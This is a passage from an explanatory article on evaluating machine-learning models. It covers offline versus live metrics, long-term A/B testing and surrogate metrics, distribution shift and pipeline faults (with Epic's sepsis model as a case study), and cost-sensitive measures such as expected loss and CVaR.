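The Amazon and Booking.com results are compatible, because picking the better of two models is easier than predicting how much it will raise sales. Suppose three new models raise the offline score by 1%, 2% and 3%, and raise sales by 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.3%. Each new model beats the old one on both measures, but the correlation between the gains in offline score and sales is zero. Amazon's best labels were also very close to its business metric, since both recorded purchases. Some of Booking.com's models predict things less closely tied to a booking, such as how flexible a traveller is about dates.

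An offline score can also predict one business metric well while moving in the opposite direction from another. Wilm and Normann tested this at the German online retailer OTTO in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025). They trained one recommendation model to predict both clicks and orders, with a setting that shifts the emphasis between the two. For two weeks in 2024, they randomly split users into five equal groups and gave each group a different value of that setting. The test produced about 26.5 million impressions.

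The two offline metrics were recall, the share of users' next clicks that fall on one of the model's top 20 items, and order density, the share of those correctly predicted clicks that end in an order.

| Offline metric, raised by 1% | Live metric | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Clicks per impression | +0.9% |
| Recall | Orders per click | −0.2% |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.3% |
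| Recall × order density | Units sold | +0.8% |

OTTO sold more units when it gave up some order density for higher recall, because the extra clicks more than made up for the lower rate of orders. A team that judged recall by orders per click would wrongly conclude that raising it hurts the business. Orders are rare, so the estimate for order density is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 2.2%. All five groups used the same model, so the experiment did not test whether these metrics would correctly rank two models of different designs.

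### Why stored data can misrank models

Stored data are a particular problem for testing recommendations, because they cover only the items people came across. Suppose model A recommends ten famous films to a user who would enjoy four of them and has already rated all four. Model B recommends ten lesser-known films. The user would enjoy eight of them, but has seen and rated only two of those eight. In the stored data, A has four successes and B has two, although B recommended twice as many films the user would enjoy.

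Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, measured how much these gaps matter. Their main film dataset holds about 32 million ratings from roughly 200,000 users of the website MovieLens, most of whom have rated only a tiny fraction of the films. It has a much fuller record for 51 active users, who said how interested they were in each film in a pool that several algorithms had recommended. Parajuli and colleagues ranked 97 versions of recommendation models by their scores on the ordinary ratings, then by their scores on the fuller judgements.

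They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For the most practical goal, a list of ten films that users very much want to see, the best offline design reached only 0.29, or about 65% of pairs in the same order. The highest value for any goal was 0.43, or about 72% of pairs. On the same scale, Amazon's 93.9% would be 0.88.

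The two models that did best on the fuller judgements ranked 22nd and 23rd under the offline design that favoured them most, and 38th and 40th under the design with the highest overall correlation. A company that sent only its top ten offline models to an A/B test would have tested neither. Parajuli and colleagues also tried common variations, such as scoring models on a random sample of films or counting only high ratings as successes, and found no design that was consistently best. Their fuller judgements come from only 51 people and record what those people said they wanted to watch, which may differ from what they would choose on a live site. The results may differ from Amazon's partly because shoppers have already said what they want in a search query.

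A company can allow for such errors by using its past tests to learn how large an offline gain must be to matter. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) reports that Airbnb considers an offline gain of 0.3% in the ranking score a promising sign that an A/B test will find a significant rise in bookings. By comparison, making the existing model 50% larger raises the score by only 0.05% to 0.1%. A company can then use the offline score to choose which models to test live, and use the live results to choose which one to release.

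### From a short experiment to the long run

An A/B test measures only what happens while it is running, so it can miss benefits and harms that appear later.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarise what practitioners know about this problem in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, using a list of propositions they drafted and then spent a day revising with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months, which is usually too short to measure the outcomes the platforms care about, such as how many people use the service daily six months later.

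Most participants did not consider it a common problem for a change to help at first and harm later, or the reverse. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. An analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that launch decisions based on two weeks of data would match those based on two months in 95% of cases.

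The Netflix figure is less reassuring for changes that look good in the early data. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports that the analysis covered 1,098 test arms (versions under test) and that the early data had 79% precision for launch decisions. This means the later data would not have supported about a fifth of the launches that the early data supported. If both percentages cover the same arms, the early data supported launching at most about 24% of them, because otherwise the mistaken launches alone would exceed 5% of the total. Most of the agreement therefore came from changes that neither set of data supported.

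Sigerson and colleagues also list cases in which the direction did reverse, and several of them involve the quality of content.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher |
| Facebook switched off some quality terms in its ranking for a random group | After a month, impressions were up by about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity was lower |
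| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher |

In each case, the version with more low-quality material looked better at first. Participants also warned about some pricing tests and about games that take more money from players, who then leave. A company should therefore ask how often reversals happen for the kind of change it is testing, because they may be common for clickbait even if they are rare overall.

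An effect can also grow or shrink without changing direction. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. When the music service Pandora tested how many adverts to play, the effects could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Either change can alter a decision if the feature is expensive to run.

The claim that reversals are rare rests mainly on the participants' own experience. They thought published cases exaggerate the problem because surprising results are more interesting to publish. However, companies usually stop a test early when the results look clearly bad, so they have few long-run records of such changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

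### Predicting the long run from early signals

The simplest estimate of a long-run effect is the short-run effect on the same metric. For example, a company might use the effect on retention after two weeks to estimate the effect after six months. Practitioners call this an autosurrogate, and participants in the workshop said it is often hard to improve on. It works less well for rare events, such as travel bookings, and for radically new products.

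A surrogate index also uses other early measures. An analyst uses data on past users whose long-run outcomes are known to fit a model that predicts those outcomes from early measures, such as clicks and return visits in the first week. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in the new experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

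Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, states the key assumption as:

E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

Here E means the average, Y is the long-run outcome, T is the version a user saw, S is the early measures and X is what the company knew about the user beforehand. The equation means that among similar users with the same early measures, the average long-run outcome doesn't depend on which version they saw. The equation fails if the change affects the long-run outcome in any way that isn't reflected in the early measures.

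Suppose a news app tests more sensational headlines, and clicks rise by 2%. In past data, a 1% rise in clicks went with a 0.5% rise in retention, so the index predicts a 1% gain. But the headlines also annoy readers, who still click during the test and cancel their subscriptions months later. If this direct harm lowers retention by 1.5%, the true effect is:

0.5 × 2% − 1.5% = −0.5%

The company would launch a change that loses it subscribers. Any direct harm above 1% is enough to make the overall effect negative. Testing on more readers would only measure the 2% rise in clicks more precisely. The company would need a measure that detects annoyance, such as a guardrail metric for complaints, or the retention data.

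The index can be wrong even when the change affects the long-run outcome only through the early measures. Chen gives an example with a hidden trait, U, which could be a user's free time. Clicks equal T + U, where T is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and the long-run outcome equals clicks + U. Under the old version, clicks equal U and the outcome equals 2U, so past data suggest that each extra click raises the outcome by two units. The new version adds one click and raises the outcome by one unit, but the index predicts a rise of two because the past data combine the effect of clicks with that of free time.

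Pandora's experiment suggests that this is a practical problem. It ran for 21 months, so researchers could compare its results with estimates from ordinary user data. Sigerson and colleagues report that those estimates were often biased, and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls.

For this reason, workshop participants preferred surrogates built from past experiments, in which random assignment rules out such hidden differences. This requires at least as many long experiments as there are early measures in the index, and few platforms have enough. The relationship between the early measures and the long-term result may also hold for only one type of change. One participant gave the example of a company that finds activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and starts sending people a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise but would no longer predict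 activity on day 60 as it did before, another example of Goodhart's law.

### Using outcomes that have already arrived

A company often doesn't have to rely on predictions alone, because some users joined the experiment early enough for their outcomes to be known. In Chen's example, a retailer enrols customers in an email test over four weeks and wants to know whether they buy something within two weeks of the email. Partway through week three, two-sevenths of the customers enrolled so far have completed their two weeks, but the retailer already knows which of the enrolled customers have visited the website. It can wait until week six, when every outcome is known, or use the visits to help it decide now.

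A method called PPI++ combines the two kinds of data. It starts from the measured effect among customers whose outcomes are complete and uses the predictions only to adjust it:

estimate = measured effect (complete) + λ × [predicted effect (everyone) − predicted effect (complete)]

The weight λ depends on how useful the predictions are. In the news app example, suppose readers with complete outcomes show an effect of −0.4%, while the predicted effect is 1.1% for those readers and 1.0% for everyone. With λ = 1, the estimate is −0.4% + (1.0% − 1.1%) = −0.5%. The predictions are far too high, but by about the same amount for both sets of readers, so the error cancels out.

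Chen compared seven methods on eleven kinds of simulated experiment and on public data. The surrogate index gave much more precise estimates than the completed outcomes alone when its key assumption held, but it could be badly wrong and still look precise when the assumption failed. On data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, the index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time.

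Comparing the index with PPI++ should in principle expose such an error, but in the email data this check flagged a problem in only 11% of trials, though it did detect the same kind of problem in an advertising experiment with 14 million users. In simulations, larger experiments made smaller violations detectable, but they also narrowed the confidence intervals, so smaller violations could make the intervals misleading. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence that the index is sound.

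Chen recommends PPI++ for the main analysis and the surrogate index as a secondary one. PPI++ needs enough early customers with completed outcomes, and those customers must resemble later ones, which a holiday or a change in advertising could prevent. In a sample of 30,000 users from the advertising data, where purchases were rare, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. A company that has to decide before any outcomes arrive cannot use PPI++.

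### Choosing between a proxy and a noisy goal

Sometimes the metric a company cares about is available during the test but varies too much to show the effect of a small change. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studied this problem in 15 Netflix A/B tests with 50 arms. The aim was to increase a metric Chou calls plays, with clicks as the proxy. About 60% of the arms had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays.

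Chou's solution is to base decisions on a weighted average of the effects on clicks and plays, with weights that depend on the size of the test. For tests with fewer than about 2 million users per arm, the best weight on clicks was 100%. It fell to 52% at 5 million users, the typical size, and to about 10% at 25 million. By Chou's estimates, the weighted average gave better expected results than either metric alone at every size, and clicks alone did better than plays alone.

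In Chou's simulations of changes with no effect on the main metric, a team that looked only at that metric would wrongly launch 5% of them. Unless the two metrics were perfectly aligned, a team that looked only at the proxy would wrongly launch more, and its error rate rose as tests got larger. This is because larger tests can detect smaller effects on clicks, including effects that do nothing for plays. A company with enough users to measure its goal directly should therefore rely less on its proxy. Even with this method, it still needs to look further ahead, because plays during a test are a short-run result.

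Amudala's PROXIMA instead scores each proxy before a company relies on it. Sixty percent of the score comes from the correlation between the proxy's effects and the long-run effects across past tests. Another 20% depends on how often the two effects have the same sign, and the last 20% on how rarely the proxy moves in the wrong direction within a group of users. In 80 simulated tests built from public advertising and video data, the best proxy led to the ideal launch decision 98.4% of the time on average.

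That success rate is weak evidence for the method, because launching was the right decision in 79 of the 80 tests. A company that launched everything would have done equally well. PROXIMA also led to the same decisions as choosing the proxy with the highest correlation. Its check on groups of users may be more useful. In the video data, the proxy's effect within a group had the opposite sign to the overall long-run effect 68% of the time, compared with 13% in the advertising data. Some of this could be noise, since the video data cover only about 7,200 people.

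### When to wait and when to keep a holdout group

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, and that a company must run at least a few to validate a surrogate. To run one, it can either extend the test before launching, or launch and keep a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the old version for months. A gradual release also starts with only some users on the new version, but it usually ends with everyone on it, leaving no one on the old version for a long-run comparison.

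Suppose a company either keeps 5% of its users on the new version while it waits, or launches to 95% and holds out 5%. Both designs measure the long-run effect equally precisely, because they have the same group sizes in reverse. The difference is how many people receive the new version in the meantime. Launching with a holdout is better on average if:

chance that the change helps × gain if it helps > chance that it harms × loss if it harms

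If early data suggest an 80% chance that the change helps, launching makes sense unless the possible loss is more than four times the possible gain. The loss should include damage that would remain after a rollback, such as subscribers who have left for good. Waiting is better when harm would be severe or permanent, or when the missing outcomes will arrive soon, as in the retailer's email test.

A holdout is most useful where early results are least reliable, which the workshop's evidence suggests is for changes to content quality, advertising and pricing. It is also useful for a new type of change, because the company has no past experiments to show whether its surrogate works there. For a minor change of a familiar kind, measuring the short-run effect is usually enough.

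Holdouts take engineering effort, and some users miss out on an improvement if the change is good. The results can also be hard to interpret. Many companies keep adding features to the version that everyone else receives, so after a year the comparison measures the combined effect of dozens of changes, not any single one. The model may also change as it retrains on new data. New customers arrive meanwhile, and they may respond differently from the people who were in the experiment.

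## What happens when live data differ from the training data?

New customers can also make a model less accurate than its tests suggested. A test score measures performance on data similar to the training data, and live data may stop resembling the training data soon after release. Engineers call this difference a distribution shift. Some shifts are harmless and others make a model useless, so a company that detects a shift also needs to know what has changed.

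### Changes in the world and faults in the record

Let X stand for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. For a fraud model, X includes the amount, time and place of a payment, and Y is whether the payment is fraudulent. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is, P(Y) how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) how likely each outcome is for given inputs.

A change in inputs, or covariate shift, alters P(X) but leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. If a payment company signs up several airlines, it will handle more large payments from abroad, but a payment of a given size and origin is as likely to be fraudulent as before. The relationships the model learned still hold, but the model may perform poorly on payments that were rare in its training data.

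Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(Y), while the cases with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose thieves get hold of a large batch of card numbers, and fraud doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of payments. A previously calibrated model still ranks payments in the right order, but its scores are now too low. A payment with a score of 0.2 used to have 1 to 4 odds of being fraudulent. The odds are now about 2 to 4, which is a probability of about 0.33. The team can correct the scores without retraining the model.

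Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X). If thieves switch from expensive electronics to small grocery orders, a €20 grocery payment becomes riskier even though it looks the same as before. The model needs new labels to learn this.

All three are changes in the world, whereas a fault in the data pipeline changes only how the world is recorded. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) write X* for the recorded inputs, so a pipeline fault is a change in P(X*|X), the distribution of recorded inputs given the true inputs X. Their example is a music streaming service that predicts churn, or which subscribers will fail to renew. The pipeline counts each user's activity by joining a list of users to a log of what they played. If the identifiers in the two tables stop matching, the join fails and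 the pipeline fills in zeros. The users listen as much as ever and are no more likely to leave, but the model receives the same zeros as if they had stopped listening.

The company may need to retrain or recalibrate the model after a real fall in listening, but if a join has failed, it needs to repair the join. Retraining on the faulty records would teach the model that inactive users are loyal.

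An organisation's method of recording data and the population it serves can both change within a few years. Mayo Clinic Platform's *lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes clinical algorithms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In 2015 the hospital moved to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes, which changed how it recorded risk factors for sepsis. It later acquired several other hospitals, including Lahey Health in 2019, and they brought in many suburban patients. Both changes made the algorithms less accurate.

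*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping causes and effects, both inside the system and in the world around it, to tell apart the possible causes of a shift in the data. If recorded listening falls, the team checks whether something upstream explains it, such as a younger audience. If the audience hasn't changed, the cause may be a pipeline fault or something missing from the map, such as a new product feature. The paper illustrates the idea with an invented company and doesn't test it.

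### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Comparing recent predictions with actual outcomes can reveal a loss of accuracy, but the outcomes often arrive late. A lender, for example, may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted. In the meantime, importance weighting can estimate current accuracy from old cases whose outcomes are known.

Suppose a model is right for 95% of old customers and 70% of new ones. Its accuracy then depends on the mix.

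| | Old customers | New customers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% |
| Live data | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80% |

Importance weighting counts each labelled case more or less heavily, according to how much commoner its kind has become:

w(x) = p_live(x) ÷ p_train(x)

Old customers get a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 and new customers a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. In a labelled test set of 1,000 customers with the training mix, the model is right about 760 of the 800 old customers and 140 of the 200 new ones. The weighted accuracy is:

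(0.5 × 760 + 3 × 140) ÷ (0.5 × 800 + 3 × 200) = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80%

The calculation uses only the mix of live customers, not their outcomes. With many inputs, there are too many combinations to count, so engineers usually train a second model to distinguish live records from old ones and derive the weights from its predictions.

The estimate is less precise than the size of the test set suggests, because the 200 new customers now carry 60% of the weight. It is about as precise as an estimate from 500 equally weighted cases. If the labelled data had contained no new customers, the formula would divide by zero, and no weighting could estimate the model's accuracy for them.

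The method also requires P(Y|X) to stay the same. Suppose the latest new customers behave differently from earlier ones, and the model is right about only 60% of them. The true accuracy is then 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, but importance weighting still gives 80%.

### When a broken join looks like a change in customers

Now suppose the mix of customers has not changed, but a join fails and half of the old customers lose their purchase history, which makes them look new. The records again show 40% old customers and 60% new ones, so importance weighting again gives 80%. The true accuracy depends on a, the model's accuracy for the old customers who look new:

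true accuracy = 0.4 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.4 × a

If the model barely uses purchase history, a remains 95% and the true accuracy is still 90%. If it relies on purchase history and a falls to 50%, the true accuracy is 72%. Importance weighting therefore gives a false alarm in the first case and understates the damage in the second. It gives the right answer only if the model does as badly on these customers as on new ones.

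Leest and colleagues measured this confusion using public data from a streaming service. They simulated a behaviour change by including more users with low activity, and a join failure by setting the activity of a random half of users to zero. They estimated the model's F1 score in each case and compared the estimate with the true score. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The table shows the average error over 30 repetitions.

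| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when users' behaviour changed. When the join failed, it was less accurate than assuming nothing had happened, because it treated users with a false zero like the truly inactive users in the old data, who were much more likely to leave.

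Optimal transport relies on the opposite assumption, that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. It pairs live records with labelled old ones to minimise the total distance between pairs, then copies the old labels across. Suppose four users played music 2, 10, 12 and 20 times last month, and only the user with 2 plays cancelled. This month's records show 1, 5, 6 and 10 plays. Pairing the users in order gives the smallest total distance, so the user with 1 play is labelled "cancelled" and the other three "stayed". These labels are right if a bug halved every count. If people really are listening half as much, more of them will probably cancel, and the copied labels will be wrong.

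When both changes happened together, the assumption that nothing had changed gave a smaller error than either method. The two changes may have pushed the F1 score in opposite directions and partly cancelled each other out, which a company couldn't rely on.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each change separately on old data with known outcomes. To make this possible, the pipeline has to log how it produced each record, including whether each join succeeded. Suppose the log shows that the join now fails for half of the old customers. The team takes its 1,000 labelled customers, removes the purchase history of a random half of the 800 old ones, fills the gaps as the live pipeline does and runs the model again. Comparing the new predictions with the known outcomes will show whether accuracy is nearer 90% or 72%.

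The team also has to use importance weighting to account for any real change in its customers, calculating the weights only from inputs the fault has not affected, such as the customer's country. It can then repeat the whole test with the join intact to measure how much accuracy a repair would recover.

Leest and colleagues tested this on twelve public datasets from the TableShift benchmark and on three tasks that run over time (churn, trip durations and loan defaults). The combined method usually had the smallest error. For churn with missing data, its average error in estimating the F1 score was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting, 0.11 for assuming no change and 0.16 for optimal transport. For loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming that the F1 score had not changed was slightly more accurate.

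Leest and colleagues also simulated twelve weeks of churn prediction with five faults. In week 6, the join to users' profiles failed for a large share of records, but repairing it would have helped little. The most valuable repair was to a table that translates payment codes. In week 12, replacing out-of-date activity counts with fresh ones would have lowered the F1 score. An alarm that reports only how much the data have changed can therefore send engineers to the wrong fault. Their method did not detect a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the churn rate almost doubled for reasons they could not establish.

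These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers inserted every fault themselves, and in the main experiments they gave the method full information about which fault had occurred. When they introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the errors grew. They also used pipelines that were simpler than real ones, and have not yet tried the method in a working company.

### A sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

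In one well-documented case, a model used in hospitals performed far worse on live data than its developer had reported. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had built it with data from three health-care organisations and reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This area is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

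In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients from an organisation that played no part in building the model. They compared the model's scores with the medical records of close to 40,000 hospitalisations at the university's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. They defined sepsis much as the federal health agencies do, and counted only scores from before the patient met that definition. The area under the curve was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

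The model's alerts also performed poorly. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports Epic's reply. The company argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first. It said the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

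A higher alert threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low area under the curve, which doesn't depend on it. Finding the 183 patients would have been a real benefit if staff had acted on the alerts. They were about 7% of the patients with sepsis, and finding them would have meant checking alerts for roughly 7,000 hospitalisations.

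### How much of the gap was due to shift?

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the gap by pointing to the labels in Epic's data rather than to differences between those patients and Michigan's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a definition that mattered less to patients and hospitals.

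*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a later study at the same hospital, supports his explanation. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020 and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
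| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same model, hospital and patients, yet the result ranges from better than Epic's own figures to no better than chance. This is partly because the model's inputs include antibiotics. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the score can reflect the doctor's suspicion. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so many of the model's correct alerts gave them no new information. Part of the fall also occurs because the model has less data early in a stay. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria.

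A model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The area under the curve was 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, 0.89 with the one most common in research, and 0.85 with the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis nationally.

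Differences between hospitals also have a large effect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version and found an average area under the curve of 0.65. Real differences between the tests, rather than chance, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

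*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions of Epic's model at four health systems. It used one definition of sepsis throughout, yet the first version's area under the curve still ranged from 0.65 at one site to 0.84 at another. That spread is about as wide as the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Some of it may still come from the labels, because the definition depends on when staff order cultures and antibiotics, which varies between hospitals.

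Labels and timing are therefore the better-supported explanation for the 2021 result, since changing the timing alone can move the score by more than the whole gap. Shift may well have contributed, but measuring precisely how much would require testing the first version on Epic's original data using Michigan's definition, and the three organisations that supplied those data are anonymous.

The second version did better at all four health systems, with an area between 0.82 and 0.92. The range fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted just the scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Each site had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from tuning and how much from the new design. In Massachusetts, the area for the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues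 excluded scores from after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

These figures are far higher than the 0.63 of 2021, partly because the 2021 study covered only patients in hospital, while the newer ones also covered emergency visits. In Massachusetts, 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. For the research definition, the area under the curve was 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Adding many patients who are easy to classify can raise this metric even if the model has not improved, so the fair comparison is between the two versions at the same sites.

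Even the second version needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the model's scores unreliable for them. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the sepsis cases. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

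### What the pandemic did to sepsis alerts

The clearest change over time came with COVID-19, which altered the mix of patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the first version's alerts before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

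The share of patients with an alert rose for two reasons. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, and the daily number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, this fall alone would have raised the share to 14%. Alerts also rose, to 1,363 a day, probably because the remaining patients were sicker.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, so these figures don't show that the model had become worse at recognising sepsis. A patient with COVID-19 may have been as ill as the score implied without needing the treatment for bacterial infection that many sepsis alerts prompt. The extra alerts added to nurses' work whether or not they were correct.

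### Models with equal test scores can behave differently

A shift can also reveal differences between models that looked interchangeable in testing. Suppose a streaming service's past data show that the users who stopped listening were always the ones who had switched off automatic renewal. One model predicts churn from listening and another from the renewal setting. They make identical predictions on every test case, so they score the same on every metric calculated from those predictions. If a failed join then sets half of the users' listening to zero, the listening model predicts all of those users will leave, while the renewal model works as before.

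A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of model repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which sets details such as the model's starting values. The resulting models had nearly the same scores on held-out data but differed more on tests designed to resemble conditions in use. For example, models that detect eye disease caused by diabetes varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The team found similar problems in models that process language and medical records.

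Even if a company changes nothing on purpose, routine retraining can replace a model with one that has the same test score but different weaknesses, and the company may not notice until the data shift. D'Amour and colleagues recommended testing models directly on the properties that matter in use, because a held-out set drawn from the training data cannot reveal these differences.

Later work suggests that ordinary test scores are still informative. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wide range of models, mostly for recognising images, and found that those with higher accuracy on ordinary test data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too. The relationship was weaker for some shifts, including one involving images of tissue from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin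 and colleagues (2023) found real datasets in which higher accuracy on ordinary test data went with lower accuracy on shifted data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of their choice of models.

The findings of Miller and D'Amour are compatible. Among models with accuracies from 60% to 90%, the test score can be a good guide to which will perform better when the data shift. It is little help in choosing between two models that both score 90%, which teams improving a mature product often have to do.

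The sepsis research contains a similar case. For comparison, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. The two models performed almost equally on scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, with areas under the curve of 0.62 for Epic's and 0.60 for the simple one. On scores from before the first sign of treatment, Epic's fell to 0.47 and the simple model's to 0.51. The models had different inputs and training data, so this is not strictly underspecification. But a hospital that relied on the usual test would have chosen Epic's model, which did worse on scores from before treatment began.

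## What losses can a good average hide?

Models with similar test scores can also differ in how much harm their mistakes do. Accuracy counts every error equally, and most other statistical metrics are also counts or averages. Risk depends on how harmful the errors are, where they occur and whether many happen together.

### When the more accurate model costs more

Suppose a company tries two models on the same 10,000 decisions. Model A makes 100 errors, of which 95 cost $100 each and five cost $50,000 each. Model B makes 200 errors, and each costs $100.

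| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 98% |
| Cost of $100 errors | $9,500 | $20,000 |
| Cost of $50,000 errors | $250,000 | $0 |
| Total cost | $259,500 | $20,000 |
| Average loss per decision | $25.95 | $2.00 |

Model A makes half as many errors as Model B and costs about 13 times as much. The last row is the expected loss. The pipeline fault in the fraud example had a single cost, but with several possible outcomes the formula is:

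expected loss = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its cost)

For Model A this is 0.0095 × $100 + 0.0005 × $50,000 = $25.95. Errors of the same kind have different costs here, whereas the weighted loss for fraud used one cost for each kind of error. The company therefore needs a cost for each case, as it would if one missed fraud took €20 and another took €20,000.

Expected loss is still an average, so it can hide rare, large losses. A hypothetical Model C that averages 2,595 errors per 10,000 decisions, at $100 each, has the same expected loss as Model A. If errors occur independently, Model C will cost between $250,000 and $270,000 in nearly every batch of 10,000 decisions. Model A will cost more than $500,000 in about 3% of batches. A company with reserves large enough only for Model C's losses might go bankrupt using Model A.

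Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, captures this difference. It is the average loss in the worst cases, and the company chooses how large a share of cases to count as the worst:

CVaR at level α = average loss among the worst (1 − α) share of cases

At a level of 99.9%, the worst cases are the ten most expensive of the 10,000 decisions. Model A's CVaR is (5 × $50,000 + 5 × $100) ÷ 10 = $25,050, and Model C's is $100. At a level of 99%, Model A's CVaR falls to $2,595, because the average now includes 95 errors that cost only $100 each. A company can also apply the formula to its total quarterly loss, which is usually more relevant to its risk of bankruptcy than the loss from a single decision.

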